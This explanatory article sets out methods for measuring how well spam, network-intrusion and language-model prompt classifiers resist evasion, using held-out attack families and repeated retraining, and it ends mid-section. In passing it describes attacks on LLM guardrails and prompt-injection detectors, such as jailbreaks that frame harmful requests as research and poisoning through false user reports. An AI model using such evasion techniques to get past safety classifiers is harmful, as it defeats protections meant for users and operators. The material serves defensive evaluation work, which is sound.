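# Measuring classifier robustness with held-out attacks and repeated retraining

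## What is being measured, and why one test of one model is not enough

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, banks use them to identify fraudulent payments, and online platforms use them to find abusive posts. Attackers change their behaviour to avoid detection. A spammer, for example, rewrites blocked messages until some get through. Robustness here means how well a classifier keeps detecting attacks as attackers adapt to it.

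Engineers usually build these classifiers by machine learning. A training program adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on many examples, and the engineers then test the model on labelled examples they kept back. That test does not show how the model fares against kinds of attack that were absent from its training data, or whether a second training by the same method would produce a model with the same weaknesses. Engineers can investigate the first question by withholding whole kinds of attack from training, and the second by retraining several times.

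### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most such classifiers output a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher for inputs that look more like an attack. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Suppose a team tests a spam filter on 1,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
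|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate mail | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The evasion rate is the share of valid attack inputs that the classifier lets through at a stated threshold, here 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The detection rate is one minus the evasion rate, or 92%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the classifier wrongly flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. A message too garbled to read may pass the filter, but it is not a valid attack because it does the spammer no good. A feasible attack is an altered input that a real attacker could produce and that still serves the attacker's purpose.

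If the team raises the threshold, the filter flags less legitimate mail but lets through more spam. An evasion rate therefore means little without the operating point, which is the threshold in use. Teams usually set it by the false-positive rate they will tolerate. At a million legitimate messages a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 wrongly flagged messages.

Summary scores can hide a complete failure. In the table above, the filter is right on 98% of messages, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right on 91%. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a real case in network attack detection. None of the models caught any of the 159 attack records from two withheld kinds of attack. Their weighted F1, a common summary of performance over both classes, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the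 test records were harmless.

Another popular summary, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four types of network-attack detector. One had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans, a kind of attack absent from its training data, but caught only 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Most of the scans scored above most normal traffic but below the highest-scoring 1% of it, where the threshold was set.

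### What attackers do and what they know

An attacker can target a classifier during training or after it is finished. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call attacks on the training stage "poisoning" and attacks on the finished model "evasion". A poisoning attacker may plant or alter training examples, while an evasion attacker alters the model's input.

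Gmail has faced both evasion and poisoning. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes an evasion attack by a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments, and who filled an earlier, invisible one with the names of reputable websites. Other spammers tried poisoning: they reported huge volumes of spam as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn from the reports. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Poisoning can require little access. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. An evasion rate doesn't measure poisoning, so a team that retrains on user reports needs other checks. Bursztein suggests keeping a fixed set of curated attacks and normal content that every new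 model must classify correctly before release.

The evasion rate also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute which changes lower its score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the resulting scores or just the predicted classes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the model can train a substitute, build attacks against it and hope they also work on the original.

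In Zaro's experiments, the evasion rate against one small neural network depended on the attacker's access. Altered attack traffic evaded the network about 24% of the time when it was built on a substitute model, 78% with full access to the network, and 81% with access to its scores alone, though the last figure comes from a smaller sample. The permitted changes were larger than Zaro describes as realistic, so these are stress-test results, but they show that the same model can look fairly sound or nearly useless depending on the assumed attacker. Every evasion rate should therefore be reported with that assumption. The most demanding assumption is an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against the particular classifier under test.

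Real attackers often use cruder methods than optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 evasive pages among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

### Test attacks that resemble the training attacks

In an ordinary test, engineers shuffle their labelled examples, train on perhaps 70% of them and test on the rest. A spam campaign consists of thousands of near-copies, so the shuffle puts copies in both the training and test sets. Even without copies, every kind of attack in the test also appears in the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test supports a claim about average performance on future data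 from the same distribution as the training data. Attackers, however, have a strong incentive to supply data from a different distribution.

One can measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar attacks by withholding an attack family, a group of attacks that work the same way, from training and then testing on that family alone. Zaro did this for six families of network attack, retraining each detector every time and resetting its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. On families present in training, all four detectors had evasion rates of about 0.1% or less. On withheld families, the average evasion rates were 24% for a random forest, 60% for gradient-boosted trees, and 74% and 77% for two neural networks. Testing on later traffic did not expose this weakness. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%, they caught at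 least 96% of the attacks, because the training and test data contained the same families.

Bursztein separates "mutated" inputs, which are variations on a known attack, from attacks nobody has seen before. A classifier's results on the first can be a poor guide to its results on the second. Zaro's detectors still caught between 91% and 99.7% of known attacks after the strongest realistic alterations. The gradient-boosted trees were as hard to fool with altered attacks as the random forest, but their evasion rate on withheld attack families was two and a half times as high.

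Training a model to resist a known attack can make it less robust to others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on deliberately distorted pictures and scored them on a scale where 100 roughly matches a model trained on the distortion used in the test. As they strengthened training against small changes to every pixel, the score against that distortion rose from 72 to 89, but the average score against six unfamiliar distortions fell from 42 to 38.

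A detector can still perform well on attacks that were absent from its training data. *PP3D* (2025) describes a detector of web pages that trick visitors into harmful actions, such as installing fake software. Its developers withheld ten campaigns from training, one at a time, and the detector caught at least 99% of the pages from each at a 1% false-positive rate. However, several of the ten belonged to the same category of scam, so similar campaigns remained in the training data when one of them was withheld. Withholding the whole category would have tested the detector on less familiar attacks.

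### One model out of many

Training involves chance. When a neural network is trained, the program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. It may also randomly alter examples to add variety to the data, or switch off random parts of the network during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists these sources of randomness. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes random steps in training random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are common choices for tabular data such as payment records.

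The seed is the number that fixes these choices, so the same recipe with a new seed yields a different model. Even reusing a seed may not reproduce a model exactly. Results can differ between software releases and types of processor, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used training library.

A run with a fixed seed is repeatable, but it may still be atypical. Summers and Dinneen found that flipping a single bit in the starting weights changed the final predictions as much as changing the seed did. The exception is a simple linear model with a standard training objective, which reaches practically the same solution every time. Retraining a spam filter of that type with new seeds will show practically no variation, so the training data has to be changed instead.

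D'Amour and colleagues call a training method underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and their ordinary test results give no reason to choose one over another. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They distinguish findings about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from findings about the procedure that made it. A team deciding whether to release one particular model can test that model, but a team that retrains every week needs to know about the procedure, because it will produce a different model next week.

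The same goes for anyone comparing two recipes after training each once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training, likens changing the seed to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In that study, the variation between training runs was about twice the error from the limited number of test questions.

### Why a bigger test set does not help

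E(f, s) is the true evasion rate of attack family f against the model that a recipe produces with seed s. Testing that model on n messages from family f estimates E(f, s). The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many messages make the estimate about ten times as precise. But the test does not measure E(g, s), the rate for another family g, or E(f, t), the rate for a model trained with another seed t. If the team in the example tested 100,000 spam messages instead of 1,000, its 8% estimate would become much more precise, but it would still apply only to the same attacks and the same model.

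A larger ordinary test set can make retraining seem to matter less than it does on other kinds of data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. On new images like those in the ordinary test set, the standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points, so the models would score nearly the same on a large enough test set. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same objects, it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. Jordan could not explain why the differences appear when the data shift.

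Differences between models trained with different seeds can be far larger under attack than on ordinary inputs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit recognisers with different seeds and stopped each one at the same accuracy. They then measured the share of inputs for which software could prove that no small change would alter the model's answer. At one size of change, that share averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between models. The experiment used small networks and 100 inputs per model, but a spread that wide is hard to attribute to the inputs, since every model was tested on the same ones.

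### Attack families by retraining runs

The full design puts both remedies into one table. Each row is an attack family that the team withholds from training, and each column is a retraining run, one complete training by the same recipe with fresh random choices. In every cell the team trains a model without that row's family, sets the threshold on legitimate inputs to the agreed false-positive rate, and records the evasion rate for the withheld family. With invented numbers for a spam filter:

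| Family withheld from training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 9% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Text hidden in an image | 86% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 90% |
| Padding with words from legitimate mail | 14% | 72% | 12% | 69% | 17% |

Text in images evades every model, which points to a systematic weakness caused by something the runs share, such as the data or the features. Padding evades two of the five models, so those misses are specific to individual runs, and the row's average of 37% isn't representative of any of the five. A team that had trained only once would have reported either a minor problem or a severe one, depending on its seed.

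Zaro's results varied little between seeds for some attacks and widely for others. Both neural networks missed about 96% of withheld denial-of-service attacks, with little variation between seeds. The random forest missed 15–19% of withheld port scans in two runs and 74–77% in the other three. One of the neural networks missed 12% of withheld botnet traffic in one run and all of it in the other four, but Zaro draws no conclusion about that family because each test had only 221 botnet records. Zaro's seeds also changed which records went into training, so the variation between runs reflects both the random choice of training data and the random starting weights.

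The computing time needed to produce such a table depends on the model. Zaro's main experiments, covering every detector, family and seed, took 76 minutes on a single graphics processor. Each of the 25 BERT models of Sellam and colleagues took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips.

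## Choosing which attacks to withhold from training

How unfamiliar a withheld attack is depends on what stays in the training data. A team can withhold attacks at five levels:

| What the team withholds | Example for a spam filter | What the test estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples | A random 30% of messages | Detection of more of the same |
| Templates | Every message built on one stock text | Detection of new wordings of known tricks |
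| Whole datasets | Everything from one spam archive | Detection of spam that someone else collected |
| Attack families | Every message that hides its text in an image | Detection of a kind of attack absent from training |
| Later time periods | Everything after June | Detection of whatever attackers did next |

The levels run roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, but they overlap. One dataset may contain the only examples of an attack family, so withholding it also withholds the family, and the attacks from a later month may all use old techniques.

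### Single examples and templates

Withholding random examples shows whether training worked at all. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a comparison of detectors for attacks on AI agents, treats the resulting score as an upper bound.

Many attacks combine a reusable template with changeable content. For example, many jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules) wrap different forbidden questions in the same role-play story. A random split puts that story in both the training and test sets. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a paper on attempts to extract confidential text from language models, tests templates and content separately. One test set has new content in known templates, another has known content in new templates, and a third has new content in new templates. If detection drops only where the templates are new, the detector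 has probably memorised templates.

A team can check for the same problem with legitimate inputs. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026) trained a filter for dangerous questions about food on three jailbreak methods and tested it on five others, with no underlying question in both sets. It also reformatted harmless questions to look like the training attacks. A filter that blocks those questions is reacting to the attack format rather than to what the question asks for.

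In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied detectors of malicious requests to websites. They took requests that exploit recent software flaws and replaced the attack in each with a legitimate value. Jev, a commercial classifier, still flagged 37% of these harmless requests, and detectors trained on older exploits flagged half or more. If tested only on the real exploits, those detectors would have received credit for recognising the shape of a request rather than the attack itself.

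### Whole datasets

Datasets differ in format, length, topic and age, none of which determines whether an input is an attack. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only legitimate inputs, a model can score well by recognising which dataset each input came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the size of this effect for classifiers that screen prompts to language models.

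Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful information, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other text that a language model processes. Fomin merged two of the datasets because they used the same set-up, leaving 17. Six of these contained only attacks, and five contained only harmless prompts. The classifier was a linear model. Its input was the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, as Llama processed each prompt.

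In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the classifier's AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then withheld one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the withheld one. The AUROC over all the withheld prompts was 0.912. The share of pairs of one attack and one legitimate prompt that the classifier ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models in place of Llama, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

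Some of that drop may come from pooling, because Fomin compared scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which may not share a scale. Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't have this problem, and it fell too. On one of the six datasets with an official test set, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin withheld the whole dataset from training, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. These accuracies use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so they aren't evasion rates at a chosen false-positive rate.

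Withholding legitimate datasets as well can reveal false positives that a test withholding only attacks would miss. When Fomin trained the classifier without a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, it wrongly flagged 17% of them.

To test whether datasets were recognisable, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the source of each prompt. Its accuracy was 89% using the same internal activity as the main classifier and 97% using features derived from a nearby layer of the model, compared with about 6% for guessing. Fomin also looked for features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset. He retrained the main classifier without each dataset in turn and divided each feature's new weight by its weight in the full classifier. The lowest of these ratios is the feature's retention. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 had a retention below one half, meaning that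 removing some dataset made them lose more than half their weight or change sign.

This evidence shows that a shortcut was available and that the classifier's weights partly depended on it, but it doesn't prove that the shortcut caused the drop. Removing the 14 features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin makes no causal claim. The one-sided datasets can't explain the whole drop either, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best recovered 0.7 points.

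Withholding a dataset doesn't help if a classifier can separate its attacks from its legitimate examples by an irrelevant difference. *AURA* (Berjawi et al., 2026) tests an email filter on two withheld collections. Both pair spam or phishing messages from 2015–2025 with legitimate mail from Enron, which collapsed in 2001. A filter could separate the two by age and style without recognising phishing. Legitimate test mail should come from the same period and kind of mailbox as the attacks.

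In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show how much a classifier's measured performance can depend on how the data is split. They divided one corpus of 43,523 prompts at random and then by source. On the random split, the best of five inexpensive classifiers came within one point (0.01) of a large neural network on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. It beat the network by more than 26 points when the researchers garbled the spelling of the prompts. On the withheld sources, all five scored below 0.43, and 72% of the attacks were confidently labeled harmless. However, the withheld sources also contained different kinds of attacks. They included AdvBench and HarmBench, which Fomin classes as direct harmful requests, whereas the training sources were mostly jailbreaks. The split by source therefore came close to withholding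 an attack family.

### Leaving one family out, step by step

A leave-one-family-out test withholds each attack family in turn. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write down the families, and the rule for sorting attacks into them, before training anything. An attack that uses two tricks, such as misspelled words inside an image, belongs to both families and stays out of training when either one does.
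2. Remove exact duplicates, and keep near-copies together on one side of every split.
3. Divide the legitimate data into a training set, a threshold set and a test set. Reserve part of every attack family for testing.
4. Take one family out of everything that shapes the model. That covers the training examples, the validation data that decides when training stops, the choice of features and settings, and any sample attacks in rules or prompts.
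5. Train on the legitimate training set and the remaining families.
6. Score the legitimate threshold set with the new model, and place the threshold where only the agreed share scores above it. With 20,000 messages and a false-positive rate of 1%, 200 messages lie above the threshold.
7. Without changing anything further, score the reserved attacks of the withheld family and the legitimate test set. Record the evasion rate and the false-positive rate actually reached.
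8. Put the family back, take out the next one and return to step 4. Repeat the whole cycle with fresh random choices.

Let m be the model trained without family f using seed s, and let t be its threshold. The estimate of E(f, s) is the fraction of reserved attacks x in f for which m(x) ≤ t.

The threshold has to be reset after every retraining because the scale of scores changes. A score of 0.5 might exceed 99% of legitimate mail in one model and 90% in the next. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold for a withheld dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Nobody would know those values in advance, because finding them requires labelled attacks from the withheld dataset. A threshold can instead be set using only legitimate data.

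The threshold set must also be separate from the legitimate test set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless inputs it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

Legitimate data can also be tied to an attack family. Suppose image-based spam is withheld, and every example in the collection came from one company's mail server. Training on legitimate mail from that server would still teach the filter something about the setting of the withheld attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* deals with this by also withholding harmless activity from the same computers as the withheld attacks.

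A high evasion rate on a withheld family could mean that the classifier had not seen the family in training or that the family is hard to detect even after training on it. A team can tell which by scoring the same attacks with a model that did train on the family. Kisielewicz and colleagues did this for path traversal, an attack that tries to reach files outside a website's public folders. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a language model fine-tuned on the other families flagged between 50% and 81% of the traversal requests, depending on the training run. When they included path traversal in training, the model flagged nearly all of the same requests, so the earlier misses came from leaving the family out of training.

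### A worked case: six families of network attack

The original plan in Zaro was to use altered and blended versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and to use withheld families only to check the substitute. The substitute failed the check, and the study became about the mismatch between the two.

The data came from CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic captured over five days. Each record describes one connection with 82 numbers, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. Zaro used a corrected version, deleted about 385,000 records that were duplicates or had contradictory labels, and kept 1.7 million. For each of five seeds, Zaro split every family 70/30 into training and test pools. Each detector trained on 80,000 legitimate records and up to 15,000 from each attack family. Zaro used another 20,000 legitimate records to set the threshold at a false-positive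 rate of 1%, and 40,000 more to check it.

The table gives detection rates averaged over the five seeds. The last row shows detection of known attacks after the strongest realistic alterations that Zaro tried.

| Withheld family | Test records per seed | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
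| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the six families | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Altered known attacks | | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |

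As a forecast for new kinds of attack, the last row would have been 24 to 72 percentage points too high. Blended attacks, which Zaro made by averaging records from two known families, were no better as a forecast, since the detectors caught between 71% and 95% of them. Ranking the detectors by resistance to altered attacks correctly placed the two tree-based detectors above the neural networks on withheld families, but it put the two neural networks in the wrong order.

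Training on one attack family can help a detector catch another without the reverse being true, as the denial-of-service rows show. Both denial-of-service (DoS) and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks flood a target with traffic, and DDoS traffic comes from many machines. Detectors trained on DoS caught all of the DDoS attacks, but the neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS attacks after training on DDoS.

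Zaro also tested two anomaly detectors, which learn only from legitimate traffic and flag whatever looks unusual. At the same false-positive rate, they caught 10.5% and 4.6% of the attacks on average. Some harmless traffic is very unusual, so an attack has to be even more unusual to rank in the top 1%. When the tree-based detectors could flag any connection they couldn't confidently classify as legitimate, the boosted trees' detection rate rose to 52.7%, but the random forest's fell to 67.0%.

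The random split puts records from the same attack session in both training and test data, which could distort the results, so Zaro also withheld families in the time split described earlier. Average detection of withheld families fell a little further, to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for the boosted trees and 18.2% for the convolutional network. The false-positive rate on the later legitimate traffic was 1.4% to 1.6%, above the intended 1%.

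On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the same three detectors caught 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5% of withheld attacks, averaged over three seeds. Each detector again showed a gap between altered and withheld attacks, but the size of the gap differed between the datasets. For example, the boosted trees caught 4% of withheld password guessing in the first dataset and all of it in the second.

Each test had only 32 web attacks, so a single attack changes the rate by about three percentage points, and Zaro draws no conclusions from that row either. Two more families, with 36 and 11 records in total, were too small to test. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* withholds a family with just two records, which is too few to estimate a rate. In Zaro's experiments, each seed changed both the data and the starting weights, so their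 effects can't be separated. The experiments also cover only network traffic, with small neural networks and moderate training, so they don't predict an evasion rate for a spam or fraud filter.

### Later time periods

In a split by time, the team trains on everything before a certain date and tests on everything after it. Attackers therefore determine what will be new to the classifier, whereas the evaluator decides this at the other four levels.

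In Android malware research, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 were commonly inflated, partly because experimenters had trained on apps newer than those in the test, which is impossible in a real deployment. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. Several methods for identifying the type of a malicious app averaged 74.9% accuracy with a random split and 56.4% with a split by time.

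A drop like this may occur because attackers invented something new, legitimate inputs changed, or the mix of old attacks shifted. A time split measures the combined effect, which is what the operator will experience, but the team can't tell from it what to fix. It also can't test robustness to an attack that is absent from the test period. To isolate the effect of a new family, a team can combine the two designs by removing one family from the pre-June training data and testing on examples of that family from after June.

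A result can also depend on which period the evaluator happened to pick, which *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "temporal luck". The paper's remedy is to train on one year, test on the next, and repeat this across the whole dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a malware detector called DREBIN averaged 0.72 across these tests and a neural version averaged 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.10. With a difference that small, either one could easily have come out ahead in a test on a single pair of years.

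The threshold must come from data that predates the test period. The protocol in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses the last weeks of the training period to set the threshold and decide when to stop training. It also calls for a random split of the same files, to show how much random splitting would have inflated the result.

Many security datasets have no usable dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to choose a dataset for its time coverage first, because no test design can make up for missing dates. *PhreshPhish* (2025) provides a phishing website dataset whose test set is entirely later than its training data. It also found that most public phishing website datasets either had no test set or had substantial overlap between training and test data.

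### How withheld attacks leak into training

An attack family left out of the training folder can still influence the model, and the best-known way is through near-duplicates in the training data. Searching for shared word sequences catches copies but not paraphrases, so *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) uses two checks. It rejects a test source if more than 5% of its documents share a run of 13 word-pieces with the training data, or if more than 5% are close in meaning to a training document, as measured by a language model. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, had little word overlap with the training data, but about 15% of its prompts were near-paraphrases of training documents.

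Attacks from different families may also share a format. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that the tool accompanying a public collection of web attacks placed every attack in the same kind of request. A classifier that saw only the format of the requests, and none of the attacks, separated them perfectly from legitimate traffic. Withholding a family from such data tests little, because a classifier can detect the withheld attacks by their format. After the researchers moved each attack into a real request, the format-only classifier did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.496. Other teams can check their own data by deleting the harmful part of each input and testing whether a classifier can still distinguish attacks from legitimate inputs.

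Leakage through tuning is harder to notice because no withheld examples enter the training set. A team that tries 20 recipes and keeps the one that does best on withheld families has used those families to choose its model. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) count choosing a threshold or a saved version of the model this way as data snooping, and they make both choices on validation data from before the test period. In leave-one-family-out tests, it is safest to reserve one or two families for a single final test and tune on the others.

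Even careful studies can let withheld data influence their classifiers. For each language model other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin picked the internal layer that gave the best accuracy on withheld datasets, which makes the classifiers look slightly better than they are. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) list ten checks for leakage and related faults, including training on random labels and testing whether scores simply track text length. They apply one threshold to all 16 of their test datasets instead of tuning it for each, but they select that threshold on the same held-out portions from which they report results. Majhi and colleagues designed eight features after inspecting attacks across their corpus, so their knowledge of the withheld sources may have influenced those features.

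Test data can also leak through pretraining, because many classifiers now start from a language model trained on much of the internet, which may include the test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes publicly available models that, when given one question from a test, produced other questions from the same test with their answers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect of leakage by adding 20%, 40% and eventually all of a test set to the training data of a model that finds flaws in software. The model's F1 score rose almost linearly with the share leaked, so even a partial leak inflates the result.

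If the developer doesn't disclose the training data, the date of an attack is the best available evidence that it is new to the model. In tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, Jev flagged at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, but those attacks had been public for years. The researchers then tested exploits published after each model's release. Jev flagged all nine of its exploits, and a rival called Clef flagged four of five. These results are encouraging, but the samples are tiny, and the evidence is weaker because Jev also tends to flag harmless requests of the same shape.

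### Public benchmarks against newly written prompts

A team that buys a finished classifier can't withhold attacks from its training. The team can only look for attacks that are unlikely to be in the training data, and keep the threshold fixed while testing them. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) did this with three published prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts and applied it unchanged to other kinds of attack. Evasion rates ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors assigned missed attacks an average attack probability of at most 1%, so a modest change to the threshold would not have caught them.

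Another approach is to write new attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen what users ask a chatbot. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts framed a harmful request as research or ordinary business. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

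These figures need correcting, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against 7% of the new ones. A model that lets nearly everything through is right about the harmless prompts, so it scores much better on the public set even if it is equally poor at spotting harm in both. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts, from which one can work out the range of possible detection rates:

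| Guardrail model | Fall in accuracy, public to new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's decline is real, but LlamaGuard's 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it was about equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian's small gap is little reason to recommend it, because it caught only half of the harmful prompts and misjudged about a third of the harmless ones.

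It is unclear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse on the new prompts. It may have been trained on the public collections, as Young suspects but can't prove, or the new prompts may be harder. Some are ambiguous. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a real supplier might also ask. The study shows that a public benchmark score can be a very poor guide to performance on other prompts, but not how much of the difference comes from leaked test data. A fairer comparison would use the same share of harmless prompts in both sets and have the same people write new versions of the public attacks, so that only novelty differed.

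### Where one family ends and another begins

Evaluators have to decide how to group attacks into families, such as whether misspelled words and inserted punctuation count as one family or two, and the decision affects the result. A critic can fairly object that a team may get almost any evasion rate it likes by grouping the attacks differently. Narrow families make the test easy because close relatives of the withheld attacks stay in the training data, as with the scam campaigns in *PP3D*. Withholding a broad family may remove so much data that the classifier has little left to learn from.

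In Zaro's results, the average detection rate depends on which attack families are included and how they are weighted. The transformer's average of 22.8% includes a perfect score on DDoS, which Zaro attributes to the presence of DoS in the training data. Leaving out DDoS lowers the average to 7.4%, while keeping it and weighting each family by its number of test records raises the average to 37.1%. The same two changes would give the random forest averages of 71.4% and 85.1%, respectively.

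*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector of attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. It caught 99.98% of attacks from withheld families with no false positives. The four families are published attack methods with the same goal. Either the detector has learned to recognise that goal, or the four methods produce similar text. The average detection rate is consistent with both explanations.

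The usual reply is to test several groupings. Researchers already group attacks in different ways. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks in *SoK* mainly by how attackers produce them, such as by hand, by automated search or with another language model. Fomin groups attacks by purpose and by where they appear. *LOKI* (2025), which is about search queries that lead to scam websites, withholds one line of business at a time, such as shopping and fashion. A spam team could group messages by evasion trick in one test and by what the spammer is selling in another.

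Fomin compared withholding single datasets with withholding whole categories of attack. For direct harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset withheld to 44.6% with the category withheld. The two datasets in that category are similar, so training on one had helped the classifier with the other. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, withholding by category lowered accuracy by only about one point. Withholding more data doesn't always make the test harder. Accuracy on one set of malicious emails rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the related datasets.

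A result is more credible when different groupings agree. If text hidden in images evades a spam filter whether the team withholds that trick alone or with a larger group of visual disguises, the choice of grouping hardly matters. If the results differ, the team has learned which related attacks the filter needs in its training data. The team should fix its groupings before training and publish the evasion rate of every family along with any average, so that readers can regroup the families. The extra training is modest, since two groupings with six and four families need ten training runs per seed instead of six.

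## Estimating the evasion rate

After fixing the threshold on separate legitimate data, a team calculates the evasion rate by dividing the number of valid attacks that the classifier let through by the total number of valid attacks in the test. Deciding which attacks belong in the denominator and how far to trust the result is harder.

### What goes into the denominator

Take the 1,000 spam messages from the first example, of which the filter caught 920. A tester now rewrites all of them to get past the filter, and 900 remain readable. Of those 900, 234 get through. The 900 include 830 messages that the filter caught in their original form, and 166 of these now get through. So do 60 of the 100 garbled messages. These (invented) counts give four different rates:

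| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 294 of 1,000 attempts | 29.4% | Nothing useful, since 60 of the 294 are unreadable |
| 234 of 1,000 attempts | 23.4% | How often an attempt yields a working message that gets through |
| 234 of 900 readable messages | 26.0% | The evasion rate |
| 166 of 830 readable messages caught before rewriting | 20.0% | How often rewriting rescues a message that the filter had caught |

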